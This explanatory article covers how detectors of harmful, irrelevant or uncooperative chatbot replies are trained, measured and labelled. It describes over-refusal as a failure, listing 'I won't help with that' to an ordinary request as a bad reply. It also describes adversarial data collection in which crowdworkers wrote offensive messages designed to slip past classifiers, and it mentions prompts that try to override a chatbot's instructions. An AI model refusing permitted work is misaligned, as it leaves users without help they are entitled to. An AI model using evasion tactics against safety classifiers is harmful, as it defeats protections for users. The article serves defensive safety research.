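# Training detectors of harmful and flawed chatbot replies on collections of bad replies

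## What a reply detector does and why it needs bad examples

A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person, usually in writing. The person sends a message, the *prompt*, and the system returns a *reply*. A *bad reply* is one that the system's makers do not want it to send. It may be harmful, such as an insult or a recipe for a poison, or it may fail as conversation, for example by answering a question nobody asked, contradicting something the system told the same user a minute earlier, or refusing to help with an ordinary request.

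A *detector* is a program, separate from the chatbot, that takes a reply and returns a score for how likely it is to be bad. Engineers usually fit a detector to examples rather than write its rules by hand. The examples have to include bad replies, which someone must first write, provoke, find or generate. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) states that most language-model products in live use have one classifier that checks the model's input for harmful content and another that checks its output.

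### Where the detector sits

Most current dialogue systems run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. As course notes from Calvin University explain, software turns this prediction into conversation by writing the whole chat as one document, with a marker before each speaker's turn, and ending it at the marker that opens the agent's turn. The model then extends the document token by token, and the extension is the reply. The chat before the reply is its *context*. No step in this procedure checks whether the finished reply is decent or relevant, so if most replies are good, it is because training made good replies probable.

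Training can also make bad replies probable. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) surveyed chatbots trained on huge collections of conversation from Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles. Such models can reproduce and even amplify the abuse and stereotypes in their sources. Developers then train the models further on smaller, selected collections, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

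An older design, the retrieval-based system, picks a reply from a stock of candidates instead of generating one. *PNEG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes the ranking model at the centre of such a system, which has to distinguish a reply that fits the context from others that do not. Much of the research on irrelevant replies developed around this ranking task.

Makers can put a check before the model or after it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) calls these pre-model and post-model checks. A pre-model check takes only the prompt, and a rejected prompt never reaches the model, which saves the computation needed for a reply. A post-model check takes both the prompt and the reply. When a language model does the judging, the instructions for the two checks can differ by only a few words. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) prints two nearly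 identical templates, one for judging the user's last message and the other for judging the agent's.

A prompt and its reply can need different labels. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but the reply may be a refusal or an account of how fire investigators work, and Lenin and colleagues count such a reply as safe. They also describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer shifts to a synthesis route after several paragraphs. A check on the prompt alone would block the first exchange, where the reply might have been fine, and allow the second. They therefore label each reply on its own content and never copy the label from the prompt.

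The prompt still helps show whether a reply is bad. In the 2021 survey, Dinan and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you!", which is harmless unless it answers a hateful message. Contradictions are a clearer case, since no reply contradicts anything by itself. A reply detector therefore usually takes the context as input but scores only the reply.

A detector only scores replies, so someone has to set a rule for what the application does when a score is high. The detector and that rule together make a *filter*. The application might cut the reply off, replace it with a stock sentence, or send it anyway and queue it for a person to review.

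### From labelled examples to a decision

Deciding whether a reply is bad is a *classification* task, which means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes, here bad and acceptable. The usual method is supervised learning, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as learning from documents that people have labelled with the correct class. Annotators label anywhere from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand replies. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers test the classifier on labelled replies kept out of training, because agreement with its training examples proves little.

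The detector typically outputs a number between 0 and 1, whose meaning depends on the labels used in training. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten people judge whether each comment in a set from Wikipedia's discussion pages was a personal attack. Suppose seven out of ten call a comment an attack. If the developers record only the majority view, a classifier trained on such labels estimates the probability that most annotators would call a comment an attack. If they record 0.7, it estimates the share who would. In both cases it learns to predict human judgements, so it learns their oddities too.

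A *threshold* turns the score into a decision. A reply that scores 0.6 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but passes if the threshold is 0.7. Someone other than the classifier's developers can choose the threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for prompts, where a consumer chatbot and a research environment would use different thresholds on the same scores.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error, so at least two numbers are needed to describe a detector. In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, the detector flags 12, and 10 of the 100 are actually bad.

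| | Bad replies | Acceptable replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false positives, FP) | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 86 (true negatives, TN) | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged replies that really are bad:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67$$

*Recall* is the share of bad replies that the detector flags:

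$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.80$$

The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{4}{90} \approx 0.04$$

*F1* combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the bad replies has an F1 of 0.18, which reflects its usefulness better than the ordinary average of 0.55.

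Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94% in the table, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 90%. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin advise against using accuracy when what is being detected is rare.

Precision and the false positive rate both concern wrongly flagged replies, and people confuse them. Here precision is two thirds because a third of the flags are wrong, but the false positive rate is low because only about one acceptable reply in 23 is flagged. Precision affects the moderator who reads the flags, while the false positive rate affects users. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a high false positive rate as a sign of an oversensitive detector that blocks a lot of safe content. Precision also depends on how common bad replies are, so *SITO* (2026) warns that precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless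 texts is a poor guide to precision on real traffic.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose that at a lower threshold the detector catches 9 of the 10 bad replies but raises 11 false alarms. Recall rises to 0.90, precision falls to 0.45, and F1 drops to 0.60. Whether the detector is now worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Google's machine learning course recommends focusing on recall when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. A company worried about weapon recipes may prefer the lower threshold, while one worried about off-topic answers probably would not.

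### Why ordinary dialogue data will not do

Recorded conversation is plentiful and includes bad replies, but nobody has marked which ones are bad, and supervised training of a detector needs a judgment on each reply. Chatbot developers have used social media conversations in bulk, and Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021) warn in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* that such data may contain offensive material. A chatbot can learn from unmarked conversation because it is trained to predict what comes next, which is already in the record.

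Annotators can supply the verdicts, but when bad examples are rare, they must label many harmless ones to find enough. In a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found that 0.9% were personal attacks. At that rate, collecting 1,000 attacks means labelling about 111,000 comments, or over a million judgements at ten per comment. To find attacks more efficiently, they turned to comments that users had made around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others, and 16.9% of those were attacks. The *prevalence* of bad chatbot replies, meaning their share of all replies in real use, differs from system to system, but wherever it is low, random sampling requires a similarly large amount of labelling.

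Irrelevant replies can be produced without annotators by replacing the reply in a real conversation with one drawn at random from another conversation. The new reply will almost always be wrong in that place. One of the training sets in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) uses five such random replies for each turn. Lee and colleagues see two faults in the method. Random replies are often so far off the subject that a model can reject them by comparing topics, so it doesn't learn to reject a reply that uses the right words but makes no sense as an answer. A random reply also occasionally fits the conversation, and a good reply is then labelled as bad. Random replacement adds no insults or dangerous advice beyond what the source conversations already contain.

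Researchers obtain bad replies on purpose. They also need good replies, because a classifier trained only on bad ones can't learn to tell the two apart. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) collected 3,000 offensive messages written by crowdworkers, then added nine harmless messages from ordinary small talk for each offensive one.

### Two meanings of "negative"

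Papers about dialogue and papers about classifiers use opposite labels for the same bad reply. In dialogue papers, a "positive" response fits the conversation and a "negative" response does not. *DRE* (2025) still follows this usage with its "adversarial negative responses", which borrow words from the context but are irrelevant to it. In classifier papers, the positive class is whatever the classifier is meant to find, such as spam for a spam detector. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) therefore makes "unsafe" the positive class.

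"False negative" is the most ambiguous term. In detector testing, it means a bad reply that the detector missed. Lee and colleagues use it for an acceptable reply that random sampling has wrongly placed among the bad ones. To avoid this confusion, this report calls replies "bad" or "acceptable". It uses precision, recall, and true and false positives in the usual classifier sense, with a bad reply as the positive.

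The choice of class also changes reported scores. In the table of 100 replies, F1 is 0.73 for the bad class, 0.97 for the acceptable class, and 0.94 when averaged with weights for class size. Dinan and colleagues favoured the F1 of the offensive class in 2019 because, when most examples are safe, the weighted average mainly measures success on the safe ones.

### From word lists to guard models

The first filters were word lists. Ross (2025), in lecture slides for the University of Edinburgh, calls dictionary-based classification old-fashioned, expensive to set up and maintain, and poor in recall because it depends on a few keywords. A list containing "kill" flags "kill the lights" but passes "I agree with you", even as a reply to a hateful message. When Dinan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, most offensive-language detection for dialogue still relied on keywords, and most of it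 checked users' messages rather than the system's replies.

Meanwhile, other researchers had been training classifiers on online comments. Wulczyn and colleagues trace machine-learned detection of harassment back to a 2009 paper. Their own 2016 classifier used short runs of characters, which handle creative spelling better than whole words do. Jigsaw, a Google unit that took part in that work, also offered Perspective API, a public service for scoring comments that many researchers used as their standard measure of toxicity. The service closes after December 31, 2026, because demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen as AI has advanced, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

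Comment classifiers judged one message at a time, which suited comment sections better than conversations. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in March 2016 after it produced offensive messages. In 2019 Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that their classifier would miss, retrained it on the results, and repeated the cycle. In the last round, the messages were set inside a dialogue. Those dialogues were between people, but the later Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection applied the idea to conversations with chatbots. *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dialogue from other text because context may amplify a sentence's toxicity or make it vanish, and because messages from users and from systems call for different handling.

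Most current detectors are *guard models*, language models fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrower task) to judge prompts, replies or both. *Defensive M2S* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, as the first. Its successors include Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and ServiceNow's AprielGuard. *Opir* (2026) finds that most of them share a design in which a general-purpose language model receives a written policy and returns a verdict in a fixed format. Since 2025, some guard models have scored replies while the chatbot is still producing them, and several of the newest accept a policy that the customer writes after training. Developers still need bad replies to train guard models, and they need far more than before. The first of two training sets for the English version of HaloGuard 2.0 contains 144,721 bad replies.

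## Deciding which replies count as undesirable

Developers of a detector must decide what makes a reply bad before they collect examples, and annotators then apply this *label definition* to each one. Some developers list prohibited kinds of content, and others write a longer policy or a "constitution" of general principles. Babakov, Logacheva and Panchenko (2023), in *Beyond plain toxic*, instead asked crowdworkers only whether a chatbot's message could harm the reputation of the company that created the chatbot. This question covers messages that encourage crime or drug use without swearing, and the crowdworkers largely agreed on the answers. But annotators following this definition would not flag a reply that hurts a user without harming the company's reputation.

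### Kinds of bad reply

The table gives an invented example of each main kind.

| Kind | Situation | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | A user misspells a word | "Did you sleep through school?" |
| Harmful advice | A user's smoke alarm keeps beeping | "Take the battery out and leave it out." |
| Harmful only in context | A user plans to drive home after four beers | "Sounds like a plan!" |
| Irrelevant | A user asks when the library closes | "The Romans had libraries too." |
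| Nonsensical | A user asks for a soup recipe | "Boil the spoon until it is Tuesday." |
| Uncooperative: evading | A user asks whether a ticket is refundable | "Tickets come with many options." |
| Uncooperative: refusing without reason | A user asks for a synonym for "happy" | "I won't help with that." |
| Uncooperative: demanding private data | A user asks about tomorrow's weather | "First tell me your bank account number." |

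An annotator who saw only the third column could recognise the insult and the nonsense but would have to guess whether several of the other replies were bad. "I won't help with that", for example, is a good reply to someone who wants to poison a neighbour's dog.

### Grice's maxims and uncooperative replies

Developers can draw on a long tradition in linguistics to define the uncooperative kinds. In 1975 the philosopher H. P. Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a *cooperative principle*, which *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) takes as its starting point for judging chatbots. Each speaker contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires at that moment. Grice divided the principle into maxims of four kinds:

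- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear.

The reply about Roman libraries breaks the maxim of relation, and the evasive one about tickets breaks the maxim of quantity. The maxims fit the other two uncooperative replies less well. "I won't help with that" is short, true, relevant and clear, so it breaks only the general principle. A demand for a bank account number can also be clear, and the problem with it is more about privacy than conversation.

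In *Annotating Errors and Emotions in Human-Chatbot Interactions in Italian*, Sanguinetti, Mazzei and colleagues built an annotation scheme on the maxims and applied it to 142 conversations between customers and an Italian telecommunications company's chatbot. They left out the maxim of quality because they assumed both sides would want to be truthful. That assumption was reasonable for a chatbot that chose among prewritten messages, but it would be a poor one for a language model, which can make things up. About 14% of the chatbot's turns broke the maxim of relation, 1% broke quantity and 0.4% broke manner. Its most common error was suggesting a change of subject when it had failed to recognise what the customer wanted.

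Two annotators labeled the errors independently, and their agreement, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, was 0.46. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Most of the disagreements were about whether a turn contained an error at all.

Small talk was even harder to label. In *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015) combined the maxims with how much an annotator needs to read or know to see the error: the reply alone, the reply and the message before it, the wider conversation, or knowledge of the outside world. They added some types from observation, for a total of 16. Three annotators labelled each reply, and their agreement was low, with an average kappa of only 0.24.

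Six years later, Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, compared that Gricean scheme with two others on 599 faulty replies. They had built one of the two by clustering researchers' comments about chatbot errors. The other combined those clusters with the Gricean scheme.

| Scheme | Kappa, two experts | Kappa, ten crowdworkers |
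|---|---|---|
| Based on Grice's maxims | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Based on clustered comments | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Combined | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Grice's maxims describe conversation between people, who rarely answer "What do you eat?" with a remark about sports. Higashinaka and colleagues argue that chatbots' errors often depart so far from normal conversation that the maxims no longer apply. Their combined scheme therefore includes plain types such as "ignore question" and "repetition", which an annotator can check without working out what the chatbot meant. They developed the scheme on other conversations with the same three Japanese chatbots, so part of the improvement may come from a close fit to those systems. Current language models make fewer of these crude errors, and annotators may agree less on subtler ones.

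### Malevolent replies

Other researchers started from what upsets users. Zhang, Ren and de Rijke (2020), in *Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses*, count a reply as malevolent if it stems from negative emotion, inappropriate behaviour or unethical values. The first level of their taxonomy separates malevolent replies from the rest, the second divides the malevolent ones into ten groups, and the third has 17 categories. These categories include violence, obscenity and negative attitudes towards a group, but also unconcernedness ("I'm not interested at all"), detachment ("Get away from me") and privacy invasion ("What's your password?"). The taxonomy therefore classes most kinds of uncooperative reply as malevolent, along with hate.

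In a test of the taxonomy, 30 chatbot users read an explanation and examples of each category and said how they would react. For each of the 17 categories, the typical participant agreed that they would end the conversation and not use the system again. Privacy invasion was among the worst categories and unconcernedness among the mildest. These answers support treating rudeness and indifference as failures worth detecting, though the participants were imagining their reactions to a category rather than talking to a chatbot.

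Zhang and colleagues then had crowdworkers label 6,000 Twitter dialogues, and the workers marked 10,299 of the 31,380 messages as malevolent. The workers, who had to score at least 90 out of 100 on a qualifying test, agreed closely (kappa of 0.80). But people wrote these messages, and they include kinds of jealousy and boasting that a customer-service chatbot seldom shows.

### Replies that are harmful only in context

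Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, concentrated on replies that look safe until one reads the message before them. Their taxonomy has six kinds. Three affect the user directly:

- offending the user indirectly, for example by turning an insult back on them
- ignoring a risk to the user's mental or physical health
- giving expert advice, chiefly medical, without being qualified to

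The other three affect third parties or society:

- agreeing with a toxic message
- expressing a biased opinion about a social group
- taking sides on a sensitive topic

The category of unqualified advice covers only general chatbots, because a medical chatbot is meant to give medical advice. The collection has no examples for the category of sensitive content, because what counts as sensitive varies too much between regions and individuals.

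The DiaSafety dataset covers the other five kinds. It contains 11,492 pairs of a prompt and a reply, of which 5,181 are bad. The pairs came from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots. Annotators first saw each reply without its prompt, and the researchers discarded replies that looked unsafe by themselves. For three kinds, annotators then judged the reply again with its prompt. For unqualified advice and agreement with toxic messages, classifiers assigned most of the labels, which were at least 92% accurate in spot checks.

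Sun and colleagues tested existing detectors on a tenth of the data. Detoxify, in the table below, is an open-source classifier trained on toxic comments.

| Detector | What it read | F1 on bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | nothing | 0.48 |
| Perspective API | reply | 0.12 |
| Perspective API | prompt and reply | 0.58 |
| Detoxify | reply | 0.10 |
| Detoxify | prompt and reply | 0.57 |
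| Build it Break it Fix it classifier | prompt and reply | 0.56 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier | prompt and reply | 0.62 |
| Sun and colleagues' classifiers | prompt and reply | 0.85 |

Detectors that read only the reply scored very low because the team had removed every reply that such a detector could catch. The Build it Break it Fix it and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifiers are a fairer test because their developers had trained them on replies in context, but they still did little better than guessing. Sun and colleagues suggest that many bad replies in those training sets were recognisable without the context, so the classifiers learned to ignore it. They also suspect that Perspective API and Detoxify scored better when also given the prompt partly because some of the prompts were toxic. If so, part of the improvement came from the user's words rather than the reply.

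Their own classifiers also had to name the kind of harm. They reached an F1 of 0.84 when given the prompt as well as the reply, and 0.71 when given only the reply. The prompt helped much more with indirect offence (0.85 against 0.63) than with unqualified advice (0.95 against 0.91), which the classifiers could often identify from medical vocabulary in the reply.

Sun and colleagues propose a two-step check for real chatbots. Detoxify first screens each reply without the prompt and flags it if it is openly toxic. Replies that pass go to five classifiers, one for each kind of contextual harm, which also take the prompt as input. Any one of them can flag the reply. When the team ran this check on three chatbots of the time, all three had more trouble with contextual harm than with open toxicity.

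### Why a reply needs its own label

Lenin and colleagues never copy a reply's label from its prompt. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how wrong such labels would be. They took 6,000 prompts from four public sources, which had marked 53% of them as malicious. Seven openly available language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered every prompt. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. They dropped 56 prompt-reply pairs that had no clear verdict, which left 41,944.

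Only 3.66% of the pairs, and 3.56% of the pairs in the test set, were harmful. At least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe, so if replies inherited their prompts' labels, a detector would be trained on "bad" replies that were nearly all acceptable. The label also depends on which model answers. For 509 of the prompts, at least one of the seven models gave a harmful reply, but all seven did so for only 18.

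The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of prompts. In two of the four sources, "malicious" means that the prompt tries to override the chatbot's instructions, and many such prompts ask for nothing dangerous. The seven models are also small, and larger ones may fail on different prompts. Even so, it is wrong to give a reply the same label as its prompt, because a refusal is acceptable however bad the request.

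Mishra and colleagues then tested five detectors on the 6,998 test pairs, with and without the reply. Their main measure was the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall, so it does not depend on one threshold. A detector that guessed at random would score about 0.036, the share of harmful pairs. The first column of figures gives the detectors' scores as released, and the others give their scores after fine-tuning on pairs from this study.

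| Detector | AUPRC as released, with reply | AUPRC fine-tuned, prompt only | AUPRC fine-tuned, with reply | F1 fine-tuned, prompt only | F1 fine-tuned, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| WildGuard | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| LAYA | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

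Every fine-tuned detector did better when it saw the reply as well as the prompt. Llama Guard 3 improved the most, from barely above chance to the best result. The other four found useful signs in the prompt alone, but more than half of what they flagged that way was safe. The comparison somewhat favours the reply, because all five detectors were trained with replies and then tested without them. A detector trained only on prompts might do better without the reply than these did.

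Given only the first 30% of a reply, the fine-tuned detectors reached about 85–95% of the AUPRC they achieved on whole replies. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest checking a reply while the chatbot is still writing it, though they did not run such a system end to end.

Annotators can also confuse the prompt with the reply, particularly if the form allows only one verdict. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, 12 annotators labelled whole dialogues. An "unsafe" label did not show whether the chatbot had complied or refused, so the team had to use a jury of language models to judge the reply again. Separate labels for the prompt and the reply would have made this step unnecessary.

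### When annotators disagree

Even with a separate box for the reply, two careful people may fill it in differently. Researchers usually report how often with kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To check their judge model, Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 of the pairs. They agreed on 92.57%. One called 161 pairs harmful and the other 103. If they had handed out those numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on 77.87% of the pairs, mostly by both choosing "safe":

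$$\kappa = \frac{0.9257 - 0.7787}{1 - 0.7787} \approx 0.66$$

The raw percentage makes agreement look stronger than it is. These figures imply that at least one of the two annotators called each of 171 pairs harmful, but both did so for only 93. Kappa corrects for this, but it depends on how common bad replies are, so it is hard to compare between datasets. Some researchers therefore also report a version that sets chance agreement at one half, which gives 0.85 here.

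Most datasets have three to five raters per item, too few to tell whether a split vote is due to chance. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far more. For its smaller part, 123 people in the United States, chosen for a balance of age and ethnic groups, each rated the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke the chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, about 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe".

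Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three reasons for disagreement: an annotator may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. This mistake is understandable, since Aroyo and colleagues describe the rating questions as asking what the "conversation" contains. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user. The experts accepted such replies, but the policy did not make clear whether changing the subject was enough.

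Differences in values are harder to isolate. In one DICES conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds warmly and moves on to Mount Everest. Most millennial raters called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The overall importance of such differences is uncertain. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them borderline. The content of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The raters judged prompts rather than replies, and the researchers had deliberately varied the prompts' harmfulness, which raises the share that content explains. Still, the result suggests that a rater's demographic group only weakly predicts their verdict.

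Language models also disagree with each other when used as annotators. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons from a public dataset, and any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the replies.

### A majority label or the whole spread

Developers usually settle disagreements among raters by majority vote, because a filter needs one decision per reply and voting removes some individual errors. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten people per item judged whether deliberately borderline replies broke a stated rule. Individual answers matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and the majority answer matched it 82.7% of the time.

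The objection to majority voting is that it treats a minority's considered view as a rating mistake. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had passed. A detector trained on the majority label would get no information about those objections. It would also get the same label from a 51% vote as from a unanimous one.

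The alternative is to keep the spread of judgments. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, set two versions of its task. In one, a model predicts the share of annotators who would choose each label. In the other, it predicts each annotator's choice. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of requests with images, records disagreement more coarsely and uses three judge models instead of human annotators. It sorts their verdicts into five levels, from unanimous "safe" to unanimous "unsafe", with three degrees of disagreement in between.

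Keeping the spread of votes is the better choice if the annotations are good enough, since a developer can compute the majority from individual votes but not the reverse. With three raters, though, the share who object is a crude estimate of opinion, because it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. And if some raters misread the task, their mistakes will look like differences of opinion, so developers need to fix the instructions before they interpret the disagreement.

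### One detector or several

Developers also have to decide whether harmful and poor-quality replies belong under one label. Some evidence favours a single detector. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they would leave an indifferent chatbot as well as a hateful one. Annotators could apply with fair consistency the combined scheme of Higashinaka and colleagues, which includes both hate speech and ignored questions. Some replies are also both harmful and poor, such as the cheerful change of subject after a claim that the Earth is flat.

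Training results give some support for using separate detectors. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Detoxify, a classifier already trained to spot open toxicity, on DiaSafety. It got an F1 of 0.79 on bad replies, against 0.85 for classifiers that started from a general language model. The earlier toxicity training seems to have made it worse at judging replies in context. A single classifier for all five kinds of contextual harm also did slightly worse than five separate ones. Both comparisons involve only kinds of harm, so they are only indirect evidence about combining harm with irrelevance or nonsense.

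Refusals such as "I won't help with that" nearly always have the label "acceptable" in data about harm, but often have the label "bad" in data about cooperation. A detector trained on both under a single label has to use the prompt to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Harmful replies and uncooperative ones also call for different thresholds, and a single score allows only one.

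One model can replace several detectors if it returns a separate score for each kind of bad reply. Developers can then set a threshold for each score and have the application block a harmful reply but rewrite an irrelevant one. To train such a model, they need annotators to record what is wrong with a reply as well as whether it is bad.

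## Bad replies written by people

Once developers have defined a label, they can ask people to write replies that fit it, ask people to write bad replies that get past an existing classifier, or search logs of ordinary conversations for bad replies that people wrote. The method affects what a detector can learn, because people write differently when they are trying to get past a classifier.

### Irrelevant replies written to order

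For *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) had people write irrelevant replies instead of drawing them at random from other conversations. Their dataset, DailyDialog++, builds on about 13,000 written English conversations about everyday subjects such as health and travel. Each annotator saw part of a conversation and wrote one to three replies that made no sense as the next message. The instructions told annotators to use words from that part of the conversation, or synonyms, antonyms and other words related to them. In one conversation, a speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake", and the irrelevant replies include an offer of cake before the gym and a request to push up the window.

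Two other annotators checked each reply and rewrote or removed any that could pass as an answer. One more person then confirmed that each remaining reply was irrelevant, grammatical and suitably tricky. This produced five irrelevant replies for each of 11,429 contexts, about 57,000 in all. Annotators also wrote acceptable replies to the same contexts.

Annotators checked 500 random replies and found that 95% were irrelevant, as intended. The bigger problem, which Lee and colleagues raised, is that random replies are too easy to reject. To measure the effect, Sai and colleagues trained three designs of classifier on random replies, replies written by people, or both. Each test contained equal numbers of acceptable and irrelevant replies, so guessing would score 50%. One design, DEB, was their own. It started from the language model BERT and had further training on hundreds of millions of Reddit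 exchanges. The other two came from earlier research.

| Classifier | Irrelevant replies in training | Accuracy with random replies | Accuracy with written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | written | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | both | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| RUBER-Large | random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER-Large | written | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| RUBER-Large | both | 79.9% | 86.5% |
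| BERT+DNN | random | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| BERT+DNN | written | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| BERT+DNN | both | 73.9% | 86.6% |

After training on random replies, DEB recognised only 45.6% of the written ones as irrelevant. More random replies would probably not have fixed this, because the Reddit training, which also used them, had raised accuracy from 73% to 84% on random replies but only from 58% to 60% on written ones. Adding 500 written replies, five for each of 100 contexts, raised the share of written replies that DEB recognised to 70.9%. But written replies could not replace random ones, because two of the three classifiers in the table became much worse at rejecting random replies when trained only on written ones.

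The 92.7% may overstate DEB's ability. It is higher than the score on random replies, which ought to be the easier test. The irrelevant replies averaged 13.8 words and the acceptable ones 10.1, so a classifier could tell some of them apart by length alone. The same pool of annotators wrote both the training and test replies, and what they wrote, such as the puns on "push up", may not resemble the mistakes that chatbots make.

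Other researchers extended the method. The DECODE dataset contains replies that people wrote to contradict what a speaker had said earlier, and Lee and colleagues had a language model imitate the irrelevant replies in DailyDialog++.

### Offensive messages written to fool a classifier

In 2019, for Build it Break it Fix it, Dinan and colleagues had crowdworkers try to fool a working classifier. Workers wrote messages that they considered unfit for a friendly chat with someone they had just met online, and earned a point for each one the classifier marked as safe. They could earn five points per round and had two attempts at each, so they could learn from a failure. The points did not affect their pay. Half the time they also received a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

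The project went through these steps:

1. Dinan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They called this classifier A0.
2. In round 1, workers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that A0 passed. The team added these to the training data and trained A1.
3. In round 2, workers wrote 1,000 messages that both A0 and A1 passed, and the team trained A2.
4. In round 3, workers wrote 1,000 messages that both A0 and A2 passed, and the team trained A3.
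5. In a final round, workers saw part of a conversation and continued it with an offensive message that both A0 and A3 passed. The team collected 3,000 of these.

For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 "standard" offensive messages with no classifier to beat. Annotators then examined 100 standard messages and 100 from round 1, without knowing which were which.

| Feature of the message | Standard | Round 1 |
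|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

With only 100 messages of each kind, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but word counts over all the messages support the main ones. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of standard messages, 2.6% of those from round 1 and 1.2% of those from round 3. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of standard messages and 9.8% of those from round 3. Workers also changed their targets, with bullying falling from 60% of the standard sample to 28% of the round 1 sample and attacks on protected groups rising from 16% to 25%.

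The next table gives each classifier's F1 on offensive messages. The last column is for a classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments and the 3,000-message standard collection.

| Test messages | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
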